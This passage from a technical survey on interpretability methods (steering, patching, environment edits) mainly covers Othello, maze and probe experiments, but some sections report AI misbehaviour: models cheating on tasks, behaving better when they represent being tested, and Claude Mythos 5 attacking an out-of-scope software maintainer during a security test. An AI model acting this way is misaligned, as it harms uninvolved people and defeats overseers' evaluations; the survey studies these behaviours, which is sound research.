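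The measure may explain part of the high reversal rate for random vectors. Azizi and colleagues' formula compares the probabilities of a target word and an opposite word after steering, without subtracting the difference that existed before. If they calculated it that way, a vector that did nothing would count as a reversal whenever the model already preferred the opposite word.

Their tests on longer responses are more convincing because they include an unsteered baseline. The language model Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A CAA vector meant to increase refusals reduced this to as little as 36%, but the same vector with its sharp part removed raised it to between 88 and 98%. Cosine similarity is evidently a poor guide to whether two vectors will steer alike, since these two had a similarity above 0.97 and opposite effects, while vectors in MetaOthello with a similarity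 of 0.67 had nearly the same effect.

A researcher steering E6 should report the average change in E7's score, the share of positions in which the score moved the wrong way, and the same two figures for random vectors. The average alone can be misleading, because a few large effects in the right direction can outweigh many small ones in the wrong direction.

### Steering a model's representation of being tested

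These problems matter to developers because a language model that behaves well only when it represents its situation as a test will look better in safety tests than it is. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested without saying so.

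In principle, a developer can use steering to find out how much a model's behavior depends on recognizing that it is being tested. They find a direction v for "this is a test", subtract it while the model works on a task, and check whether the model behaves worse.

Anthropic has studied the effect of suppressing such representations in Claude Mythos, according to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. (A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

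The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often test awareness seems to affect the model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and a judge then connected a representation of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card contains little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Reading activations is closer to probing than to intervening, so the 43% figure doesn't establish that effect.

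A steering experiment would need random vectors of the same length to estimate how much steering changes behavior regardless of direction. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks without steering, on 30% when the developer subtracts the test-awareness direction, and on 25% with random vectors. Random vectors account for 15 of the 20 percentage points of increase, probably because any push of that size makes the model less careful, so only the other 5 points are evidence about test awareness.

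The developer should also measure what the model does, not only what it says. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. Similarly, subtracting a vector might stop a model from mentioning tests while it still acts as if it were being tested.

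A prompt change can suggest a prediction to test by steering. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative. If the line works by making Fable 5.2 represent the task as a test, then subtracting the test direction with the line still in place should raise cheating back toward 34%, and subtracting random vectors should not. If cheating stays near 7% even when the subtraction is strong enough to remove the representation, the line probably works in another way, such as by suggesting that honest behaviour matters more than a high score.

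## Editing the environment

The line that mentioned a benchmark and lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate was an environment edit. In other tests, a researcher moves a wall in a maze, blocks a road on a map or alters a stated fact, then checks whether the output changes as it should if the AI is using a world model.

Editing the environment needs no probe, vector or source run, and it works on models whose activations only the developer can see. Unlike patching and steering, it always leaves the network in a state that some input produces, although the edited input may be unlike the training data. If a network was trained only on mazes with an exit, its state for a sealed maze could be as unusual as any state a patch creates. Environment edits also can't produce some states worth testing, such as those for Othello boards that can't arise in a game.

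### Side routes from the input

Suppose a language model reads a description of a house and must get from the hall to the kitchen. The shortest way is through the study, but there is a longer way through the garden. The researcher changes "the study door is open" to "the study door is locked". A model that represents the layout of the house should now choose the garden route.

Let W be the state of the door in the described house, X the network's representation of the door, and Y the probability that the network chooses the garden. Editing the prompt is a sound intervention on W because the researcher sets the door's state directly, the rest of the house stays the same, and the unedited prompt provides the comparison.

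The edit, treated as an intervention on X, violates Woodward's requirement that an intervention affect Y only through X. The word "locked" may raise the probability of "garden" simply because people in the training texts often go round the outside when they find a door locked. The edit would then change Y without going through any representation of this house. It can also fail the control condition, because the network may not update X.

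If the output changes, the researcher learns that the network responds to the described change, but not how. If the output stays the same, either X did not change or it did and the later layers did not use the change.

Better edits can make it less likely that the model is relying on a surface cue. The researcher could instead lock a bedroom door, which adds the same word but should leave the route unchanged. They could also lock the door between the study and the kitchen, which makes the study a dead end even though its door from the hall is still open. The more steps it takes to work out the consequence of an edit, the harder it is for a simple association to produce the right answer. But these edits can only rule out cues the researcher has thought of.

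### Crossing worlds with states

Combining the edit with activation patching gives a more direct test. The researcher runs the model on the old description (door open) and the new one (door locked), and patches the activations that supposedly encode the door from one run into the other. This gives four combinations. The figures below are invented probabilities of the new action, going through the garden:

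| | Old state (door open) | New state (door locked) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old world (text with "open")** | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| **New world (text with "locked")** | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Write P(w, s) for the probability when the text describes world w and the patched activations come from world s. The ordinary environment edit compares two opposite corners of the table:

total effect = P(new, new) − P(old, old) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

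The other two cells divide that total:

effect through the patched state = P(old, new) − P(old, old) = 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70,

effect by other routes = P(new, old) − P(old, old) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

In this example, most of the effect runs through the patched state. In the new world, changing the state adds 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and with the new state in place, changing the text adds 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. The split is the same whichever row or column the researcher uses.

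Real results need not be so tidy. Suppose P(old, new) were 0.40, with the other cells unchanged. The state would then add 0.35 in the old world and 0.70 in the new one, while the text would add 0.15 with the old state and 0.50 with the new one. The two effects measured from the old–old corner come to only 0.50, which leaves 0.35 of the total unexplained. The missing part is the interaction:

P(new, new) − P(old, new) − P(new, old) + P(old, old) = 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35.

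An interaction like this arises when the network changes its route only in response to the state and the cue together. If either one is enough, the interaction is negative because adding the second has little further effect. In both cases, no single share of the effect can be correctly attributed to the state, so the researcher should report all four cells.

Whether the split adds up also depends on the scale. The invented figures add up exactly as probabilities, but not as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are a more natural scale for a network that computes scores and converts them into probabilities at the end. In log-odds, the state adds 4.04 in the old world and 3.58 in the new one. The effects of the state and the other routes, both measured from the old–old corner, sum to 5.60, but the total effect is 5.14.

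The meaning of the 0.70 depends on how much the researcher patched. If the patch replaces the residual streams of all the tokens at one layer, the remaining layers receive nothing from the target's own text. P(old, new) must then equal P(new, new), and the whole effect, including any effect of the word "locked", appears to run through "the state". If the patch misses a second copy of the door's status, that copy's influence appears under "other routes". The design therefore works only if the patch covers the hypothesised representation and little else.

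Patching between two texts that describe the same house in different words is also useful. If the patch carries only the layout, the output should not change. Results from the mixed cells of the table call for some caution, because those cells combine a text and a state that never occur together naturally.

### Detours in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the best-known environment edits, reported in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the models almost always produced legal routes, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

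The team then forced detours. At each step, with a small probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. A driver with a map would find another way, but for a network trained on shortest routes, detours at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. The street map the team reconstructed from the network's routes contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

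Such a failure could mean that the network has no coherent map, or that it has one but can't use it after a sequence of turns unlike any in its training data. A shortest route never doubles back, so a forced detour produces an unfamiliar input as well as a new position. In the experiments, a network trained on random walks through the same streets coped far better with detours. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, because random walks include wandering routes and also cover more of the city, which gives a network more to build a map from.

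The team also ran a test without forced turns. When two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network that tracks its position should accept the same continuations after either route. The networks trained on shortest routes often failed this test too, and detours are a less plausible explanation for this failure.

### One maze in two formats

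Comparing two routes to one intersection changes the input and keeps the situation fixed. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, did the same with mazes. They gave four language models each maze either as a list of connected squares, such as "(0,0) <--> (0,1)", or as a grid of characters in which "#" marked a wall. There were 50 mazes of each size, and the model had to write out the shortest path. One prompt asked only for the path, and another told the model to reason step by step first:

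| Model | Prompt | 5×5, list | 5×5, grid | 9×9, list | 9×9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | path only | 8% | 34% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | step by step | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | step by step | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | step by step | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | step by step | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

With step-by-step reasoning, three of the four models did much better with the list. GPT-5-mini's two 5×5 scores differ by only one maze, and Gemini did worse with the list when the prompt asked only for the path. The team concludes that the models lack robust spatial world models and rely on reasoning specific to each format.

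The results are evidence against a single map that a model can build equally well from either format, but a model could still have a good map that it can build from only one of them. The list already states which squares connect, so a model can search it in writing without building a map. Gemini wrote out such searches when asked to compare distances in mazes given as lists. With the grid, a model first has to work out which squares are neighbours, and its errors may come from that step.

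The scoring probably understates the models' ability too. Answers had to match the reference path exactly, although the mazes contained loops and more than one workable route. The models date from 2025, so the scores are also a poor guide to current ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is purely behavioural and that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently. Patching the state formed from the list into a run on the grid could test this. If the model then solved the maze, its difficulty would be in reading the grid.

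A smaller experiment in the same study shows how much unfamiliar inputs can lower performance. T5, an older type of language model, was trained on 5×5 mazes and found the correct path in 80.6% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9.3% of 9×9 ones. A copy trained on 9×9 mazes solved 53.7% of the larger ones, so 44 of the 71 percentage points lost on the larger mazes came from the lack of training on that size. A researcher who edits an environment and sees the network fail can run a similar control by training a second copy on edited environments.

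### Moving the furniture

Unlike these tests, *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes a situation that the network has already taken in. Models explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects, four of which were then secretly moved or turned. The models kept their record of the first visit, explored again and reported what had changed. They received short descriptions such as "chair, front-left, near" in one version and images of the same rooms in the other.

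At each step, the team asked the model to write down a map with every object's position and the direction it faced. To measure how far an old belief persisted, they compared two errors for each moved object. Let b_old and b_new be the reported positions before and after the second visit, and g the true new position. The measure, which the team calls belief inertia, is

inertia = cos(angle between b_new − g and b_old − g) × exp(−|b_new − b_old|²/2σ²),

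where σ is the model's typical error on objects that did not move. Suppose a chair moves four squares along a wall, from 0 to 4, and σ is 2. A model that still reports 0 scores 1. If it reports 1, the remaining error points back toward the old position and the score is 0.88. If it reports 3, the error points the same way, but the report has moved so far that the score drops to 0.32. Random errors around the new position should average out to about zero. For direction, inertia is simply the share of turned objects for which the model reports the same direction as before.

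| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying moved objects (F₁) | 98.4% | 98.8% | 68.0% | 82.5% |
| Identifying turned objects (F₁) | 97.9% | 98.7% | 14.3% | 23.9% |
| Inertia, position | 12.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 14.4% |
| Inertia, direction | 5.5% | 7.9% | 68.9% | 51.1% |

The F₁ score penalises both missed changes and false alarms. Both models revised their maps well with text, but with images they missed many changes and often repeated their old reports. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to overwrite the first map.

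That interpretation is fairly convincing for position but not for direction. When an object first came into view in the image version, GPT-5.2 reported its direction correctly only 33.5% of the time and Gemini 43.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A model that can't see which way a chair faces and always answers "north" would score 100% for inertia without holding on to any earlier belief. A control would show the changed rooms to a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the originals. If the fresh copy makes the same errors, the cause is its vision; otherwise, it is the record of the first visit.

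Moving a chair changes the room, but the old observations remain in the model's input. The model may copy an answer from them without using any internal map of the room.

The measured "belief" is only the map the model writes down. Zhang and colleagues tested how closely this map matches the information the model uses to answer. Supplying the true map raised accuracy on spatial questions to about 95%, so a map in this format can hold the necessary information. But making the models write out their own maps before answering slightly lowered their accuracy, which suggests that the written map leaves out something the model has. Across scenes, map correctness and accuracy on the questions had a correlation between 0.42 and 0.65, so map quality accounts for roughly 17 to 42% of the variation in accuracy. A wrong map is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure the model's internal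 state.

### Changing what the text means

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Jin and Rinard kept the text the same and changed its meaning. They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, each paired with examples of the grid before and after the program runs. The transformer was trained only to predict the next token, but it eventually wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new problems. Probes could also read facts about the robot partway through a program, such as which way it was facing.

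As with the first Othello probes, the activations might record only the commands, and the probe might be working out what the robot does from them. To test this, Jin and Rinard reassigned the meanings of the commands, so that a command for one movement stood for another. They recalculated what the robot would do under the new meanings and trained new probes to read those results from the same activations.

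The network processed exactly the same text, so nothing inside it changed. If the activations held only a record of the commands, a probe could apply the new meanings about as easily as the old ones. The new probes did clearly worse, so the network had already partly interpreted the commands under their original meanings. This inference holds only if the new meanings are no harder to compute than the old ones.

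This intervention changes the link between the text and the world, and its outcome is the probe's accuracy, not the network's output. It excludes one explanation of a successful probe but does not test whether the network uses the information the probe reads. The same control would work for Othello-GPT. A researcher could take lists of moves that are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip, calculate the boards under NoMidFlip's rules, and train probes to predict those boards. Othello-GPT learned only ordinary Othello, so these probes should do worse wherever the two games' boards differ.

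### Telling a model that its target is real

An environment edit can also test what a model represents about the people its actions affect. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attempt caused no harm. The model had described the maintainer as simulated. If it attacked because it represented the maintainer that way, telling it that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

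Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's transcript with a summary of its work so far. The team took the summary from just before a key step and replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, with another program simulating the results of its actions.

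The clarifications did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. With all 16 in place, it attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. In separate runs, the team asked the model directly about the situation. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

Another edit added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model then continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs, so the summary did affect its behavior. But this edit is a poor test of whether the model represented the maintainer as real, because an instruction can stop an attack without changing that.

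The answers don't establish that Mythos 5 represented the target of its attack as a real person, because asking a question is itself an environment edit. The question becomes part of the input, and the model computes a new state to answer it. The answer shows what the model can infer from the summary when asked about the issue, which may differ from what it represents while working on the task.

The wording of the question mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often gave answers that conflicted with their behaviour when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear conflict when asked whether the maintainer was real.

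The team also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. As the runs progressed, the model increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the shift. Another model judged that what Mythos 5 observed counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, was neutral in six and supported a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues see the shift as a sign of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue, but they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect. The model's input also included its own earlier steps, and a record of having pursued the maintainer may be a cue that the maintainer is a legitimate target.

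The replays also add a complication because the maintainer in them really was simulated. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of runs whether its tools were simulated, so the simulation probably had little influence on its behaviour. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it recognised simulations too often.

Two explanations of Mythos 5's behaviour remain. It may not have represented the maintainer as a real person during the task, despite the clarifications, or it may have done so and attacked anyway. The two-by-two design could help separate these explanations if researchers found the activations that encode "this is a real person" in runs where the model gives that answer, then patched them into a run where it is about to attack. If the model stopped, and patching in unrelated content did not stop it, the representation was probably missing or too weak during the task.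 If the activations were already present before the patch and the attack continued, a missing representation would not explain the attack.

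## Checking that only the intended variable changed

An edit built from examples can change a second property just because the two properties tended to occur together in those examples. Take a toy network whose state is (A, B), where A and B are properties with the value 0 or 1. In the researcher's examples, B is 1 in 80% of the cases where A is 1 and in 20% of the cases where A is 0. To get a steering vector for A, the researcher subtracts the average state without A from the average state with it:

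(1, 0.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6).

Suppose the network outputs "yes" whenever the second number is above 0.5, so its output doesn't depend on A. Adding the vector to the state (0, 0) gives (1, 0.6), and the output flips from "no" to "yes". This flip happens in 80% of the cases where A is 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses A. The edit is fat-handed because it also changes B.

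If the researcher balances the examples so that B is equally common with and without A, the vector becomes (1, 0) and the effect disappears. The researcher can do this by discarding some examples or by using pairs that differ only in A. Training a probe instead of subtracting averages does not always fix the problem. Linear regression would find (1, 0) even from the unbalanced examples, but only because the first number records A perfectly. If that number were noisy, B would help to predict A, and the regression would give B some weight.

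### Two scores for an edit

A good edit changes the target property fully and leaves the other relevant properties alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these completeness and selectivity. They measure both with validation probes, which they train separately from any probe that helps to make the edit:

completeness = 1 − d(reading after, intended reading)

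selectivity = 1 − d(reading after, reading before) / d_max

Here d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and d_max is the largest change possible from the starting point. If an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probe for another noun gave "plural" 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 after it, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to zero because its completeness is close to zero.

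They compared six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In a sentence such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy". The target property was the number of the subject (singular or plural), and the property that should stay the same was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". These are the final-layer results at each method's most reliable setting:

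| Method | How it edits the state | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | pushes it across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
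| INLP | erases the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases a minimal set of predictive directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods were the most reliable in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. A method that passes at one layer therefore needs to be checked again at another.

Stronger edits were more complete but less selective. The gradient methods disrupted BERT's choice of verb most at strengths above their most reliable setting, where selectivity had already dropped. A researcher who picks the strength with the largest effect on the output will therefore tend to pick a fat-handed edit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes the related point that, with powerful edits, it is hard to tell whether the target property or collateral damage changed the output.

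Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, report higher scores for an edit that needs no probe. They adjust the final-layer state directly to raise the score of one verb form, such as "are", and lower the score of the other. On sentences from the same collection, this method had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. But the method is designed to change the output, so a changed output is not evidence that the model uses the subject's number, even if both scores are good.

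A high selectivity score is also uninformative when even a bad edit could not have changed the property that was supposed to stay the same. On another set of sentences, all four methods scored exactly 1 in both models tested. The property that was supposed to stay the same was the type of the most recent preposition, and those sentences probably contained no preposition.

### Scoring answers

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, judge side effects by the model's answers, not by probes. Their benchmark covers things such as cities, which have a country, a language, a continent and so on. The researcher patches part of the activations for "Tokyo" into prompts about Paris. If the patch carries only the continent, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". There are two scores:

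- Cause is the share of patches that give the targeted attribute the source's value.
- Isolation is the share of patches that leave another attribute unchanged.

The overall score is the average of these scores. On entities the methods had not been trained on, copying the whole state in Llama2-7B scored 40.5%, distributed alignment search (DAS) scored 56.5%, and a version of DAS that also penalises changes to other attributes during training scored 60.1%.

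These figures need a baseline, because a patch that does nothing has a cause score near 0% and an isolation score near 100%, which average to about 50%. Copying the whole state therefore scored worse than doing nothing. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case with Nobel laureates, in which one version of the method changed the targeted attribute in only 2.0% of cases and preserved the others in 98.8%. The average of 50.4% looks acceptable, but the harmonic mean would be 3.9%. It is better to report cause and isolation separately.

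Sun and colleagues' best version averaged 84.7% on Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0% for the DAS variant with the penalty. For cities, its cause score was 70.8% and its isolation score 93.9%. The method uses a second network to select which tokens and directions to patch. If that network can detect which attribute the prompt is about, it can patch only when the prompt concerns the target attribute. The isolation score would then be perfect even if the model had no separate representation of that attribute. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding that information from the second network. The general precaution is to fix the edit before choosing the questions.

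In later results too, learned directions isolate attributes better than whole states do. *MIB* (2025) reports that, for the country variable in Gemma-2 2B, copying the whole state gives accuracy around or below 50%, while DAS gives high accuracy in layers 18 and 19. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from low-dimensional and nonlinear mappings. The nonlinear gains warrant some caution because Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible mappings can fit even untrained networks.

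### Where side effects come from

Balanced examples do not help if the network encodes two properties along overlapping directions, because changing the state along one direction also changes it along the other. In RAVEL, latitude and longitude remained entangled under all five supervised methods, as did country and language. Sun and colleagues also found very similar directions for latitude and longitude in a different model.

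In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the problem comes from correlated examples. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often particular values occurred together. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Most features tracked only one concept, so steering a feature should have changed only that concept.

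Setting one feature usually changed several values. The team divided each feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on the values of all the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Because the sum covers seven to nine other values, a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that each side effect was larger than the intended effect. With eight other values, a ratio of 0.29 means that the average side effect was about 43% as large as the intended one. The team also set each feature to five times its highest normal activation, which may have increased the side effects. Raising the correlation in the training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9 left the pattern of side effects much the same, so that correlation can't be the main explanation.

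Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But each feature changed several concepts, so additive effects don't show that the features control separate things. Testing for that requires measuring the side effects.

Erasure can remove more than the named property and still leave some of that property behind. To erase a direction v from a state h, the researcher computes

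h − (v · h / |v|²) v.

In the toy network, erasing the direction (1, 0.6) turns the state (1, 1) into (−0.18, 0.29). The second number drops below 0.5, so the output flips to "no", even though A is irrelevant to the output. The erasure also leaves information about A in the state. The quantity −0.6A + B survives and has a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B, so a nonlinear probe could still recover A. Erasing a second direction would remove A completely, but it would also remove B.

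In Canby and colleagues' experiment, the erasure methods did badly on completeness and fairly well on selectivity. The low completeness scores may be partly due to the validation probes. Subjects in English sentences are either singular or plural, so the probes had not been trained on states like the ones erasure produces, which are neither. AlterRep used the same linear probes as INLP and was perfectly complete, which suggests that INLP had found suitable directions. Replacing a value seems safer than erasing it when testing a claim about what that value does.

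### Problems with the validation probes

A validation probe can indicate a side effect that didn't happen. Millière and Buckner note that probes may pick up spurious correlations. In the toy example, a probe for B trained on noisy, unbalanced data would give some weight to A. An edit that changed only A would then also change the probe's reading for B. Canby and colleagues guarded against this by training the validation probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the training data for the probes used to make the edits, since researchers often can't remove it in practice.

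A probe can also miss a real side effect. The network may hold a second copy of B that the probe doesn't read, or the edit may change a property that no probe tests. Probes are also imperfect on the properties they do test. The validation probe for the nearer noun was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the subject. Linear and nonlinear validation probes gave similar results, which suggests that the findings don't depend on the choice of probe, but doesn't show that untested properties stayed the same.

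The opposite problem is a change that doesn't matter, such as a new reading for A1 that has no influence on E7's score. Checking the network's answers or moves helps because they depend on what the network uses. But this check can only reveal side effects on properties that affect at least one tested output.

### Side effects and consequences

Some other variables should change. In the earlier Othello position, E5 is "mine", E6 is "yours" and E7 is empty. For this example, D6 is also "yours", and C6 and F6, on either side of D6 and E6, are empty. B2 is empty too, and playing there is legal because the opponent's discs on C3 and D4 lie between it and E5. The example assumes that no other lines affect moves on E7, C6 or B2.

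The researcher now sets E6 to "mine" and sees some of these changes:

| Change | What it is |
|---|---|
| The player has one more disc | true by definition |
| E7 becomes illegal | a consequence: there is no longer a disc to sandwich |
| C6 becomes legal | a consequence: C6 and E6 would sandwich D6 |
| E5 reads "yours" at the edited layer | a side effect |
| B2 becomes illegal | a sign of a side effect: B2 depends on E5, not E6 |

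An edit should not be penalised for changes that follow from the intended one. RAVEL's isolation score can penalise such changes, because a city's country determines its continent. If a model works out the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, but if the model stores the two separately, the new continent is a side effect.

If an edit also changes variables other than the intended one, the layer where each extra change first appears helps to distinguish side effects of the edit from consequences of the intended change. An extra change at the edited layer is a side effect unless it follows by definition from the intended change, while one that first appears in a later layer may be a consequence. The researcher can test whether an extra change contributes to the effect on the output by restoring the old value where the change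 appeared and checking whether the output still changes.

Another check is to reverse the experiment. If the model derives the continent from the country, editing the continent should not change the country. If the two directions overlap, editing either variable can change the other, because the dot product of two directions is the same in either order. Huang and colleagues found that editing along ordinary DAS directions for latitude also changed longitude, and that editing along those for longitude also changed latitude. Neither coordinate determines the other, so overlap is the more likely explanation.

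### Controls worth running

For the edit to E6, the following controls cover different faults:

1. Random directions of the same length. These detect general damage, but they will rarely reproduce a leak into one particular square.
2. Directions for unrelated properties, built by the same method and scaled to the same length. "Mine" on A1 is a good choice, because no line through E7 includes A1. If this edit also lowers the score of E7, the method may be pushing every square toward "mine".
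3. The same edit without the suspected side effect. The researcher removes the part of the vector that changes the reading for E5. If the score of E7 still falls, that part was not needed for the effect.
4. Outputs that should not move. B2 should stay legal after a clean edit to E6. If the edit also turns E5 into "yours", B2 should become illegal, and no probe is needed to see it.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used the second kind of control on language models solving spatial puzzles. Removing features that tracked spatial information lowered accuracy by 14.5% on puzzles about following movement commands, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. They also report a 29% drop on puzzles about which way someone is facing. That drop must be relative, because the models had answered at most 28% of those puzzles correctly, and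 it would leave accuracy at about 20% at best. The direction could barely be decoded with linear probes, and An and colleagues describe the original performance as near chance. A model that is mostly guessing has little ability to lose, so the contrast with the control features is much weaker evidence for these puzzles than for the movement commands.

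## When an altered state is off-manifold, and when that matters

An edit to E6 can pass all these controls and still put the network into a state that no real game produces. Researchers call the region that a network's states occupy on natural inputs the activation manifold, and a state outside it is off-manifold. They use the word for at least four different conditions:

1. No exact match: no input produces exactly this state.
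2. Distance: the state is far from every state that inputs produce.
3. Wrong for its class: the state is unlike the natural states that have the intended value. For example, an edit that should set E6 to "mine" might produce a state found only in games where E6 is empty.
4. Unnatural combination: each part of the state occurs on natural inputs, but the parts never occur together.

An altered state can fail to match any natural state exactly without changing how the network behaves. For example, a vector that differs from a natural one by a billionth of a unit probably has no exact match, but nobody would expect the network to behave differently because of it.

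### Full patches and unnatural combinations

A whole vector copied from another run is one the model produced naturally, but it may not fit the rest of the target run. Suppose a researcher replaces Othello-GPT's residual stream for the last move, after the fourth layer, with the one from another game. The streams for the earlier moves still come from the target game, and attention in later layers retrieves information from them. Those moves led to a different board from the one the last token now encodes.

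Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe how such a conflict can distort the results of ablation, which measures how much a component matters by replacing its value with an uninformative one. The replacement deletes information about the input, but it may also insert false information, an effect they call spoofing, and the network may then respond as if it had received a different input. If the false information conflicts with what other components encode, later activations may become incoherent, because training never shaped the network's response to such a conflict.

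To estimate how much damage spoofing does, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that least damaged GPT-2 Small's predictions on sentences about people like Mary and John. A constant contains no information about the particular sentence, so any further damage from a value copied from a random sentence must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did only 17.7% as much damage as the copied value, so most of the damage from copying a natural value came from putting it in the wrong sentence. When the source was the same sentence with different names, the figure was 88.9%. This is a good reason to match the source and target closely, although a matched source may also do less damage because it preserves some useful information.

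A full patch can also have almost no effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave two language models, Qwen and Llama, ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They then copied the last token's residual stream from this prompt into one that had the same examples with the answers shuffled. When they copied it at one layer and every later layer, both models chose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Copying it at that first layer alone produced 1.4% of that gain in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama.

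The earlier tokens still held the shuffled examples, and later layers could retrieve information from them. Or the patch may have failed because the last token did not yet encode the task at that layer, which was early in both models. In either case, the failed patch is not evidence that the models don't represent the task.

An unnatural combination can also produce an effect that looks right. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of a layer that computes

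y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and bases a decision on the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. Now copy h₂ from the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) into the target state (1, 1, 1, 1). The result is (1, 3, 1, 1), and y falls from 1 to −1, exactly its value in the source. A researcher would conclude that the network bases its decision on h₂. Grant and colleagues think that such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

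### Why swapping coordinates leaves the manifold

Grant and colleagues also prove that patching single coordinates will eventually create unnatural states for almost any shape of manifold. In the simplest case, the natural states of a class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two states on its edge:

source = c + (r, 0) and target = c + (0, r).

Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives

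patched = c + (r, r),

which is √(r² + r²) = √2 r from the centre, or about 1.41 radii. Both original states belonged to the class, but the patched one lies outside it.

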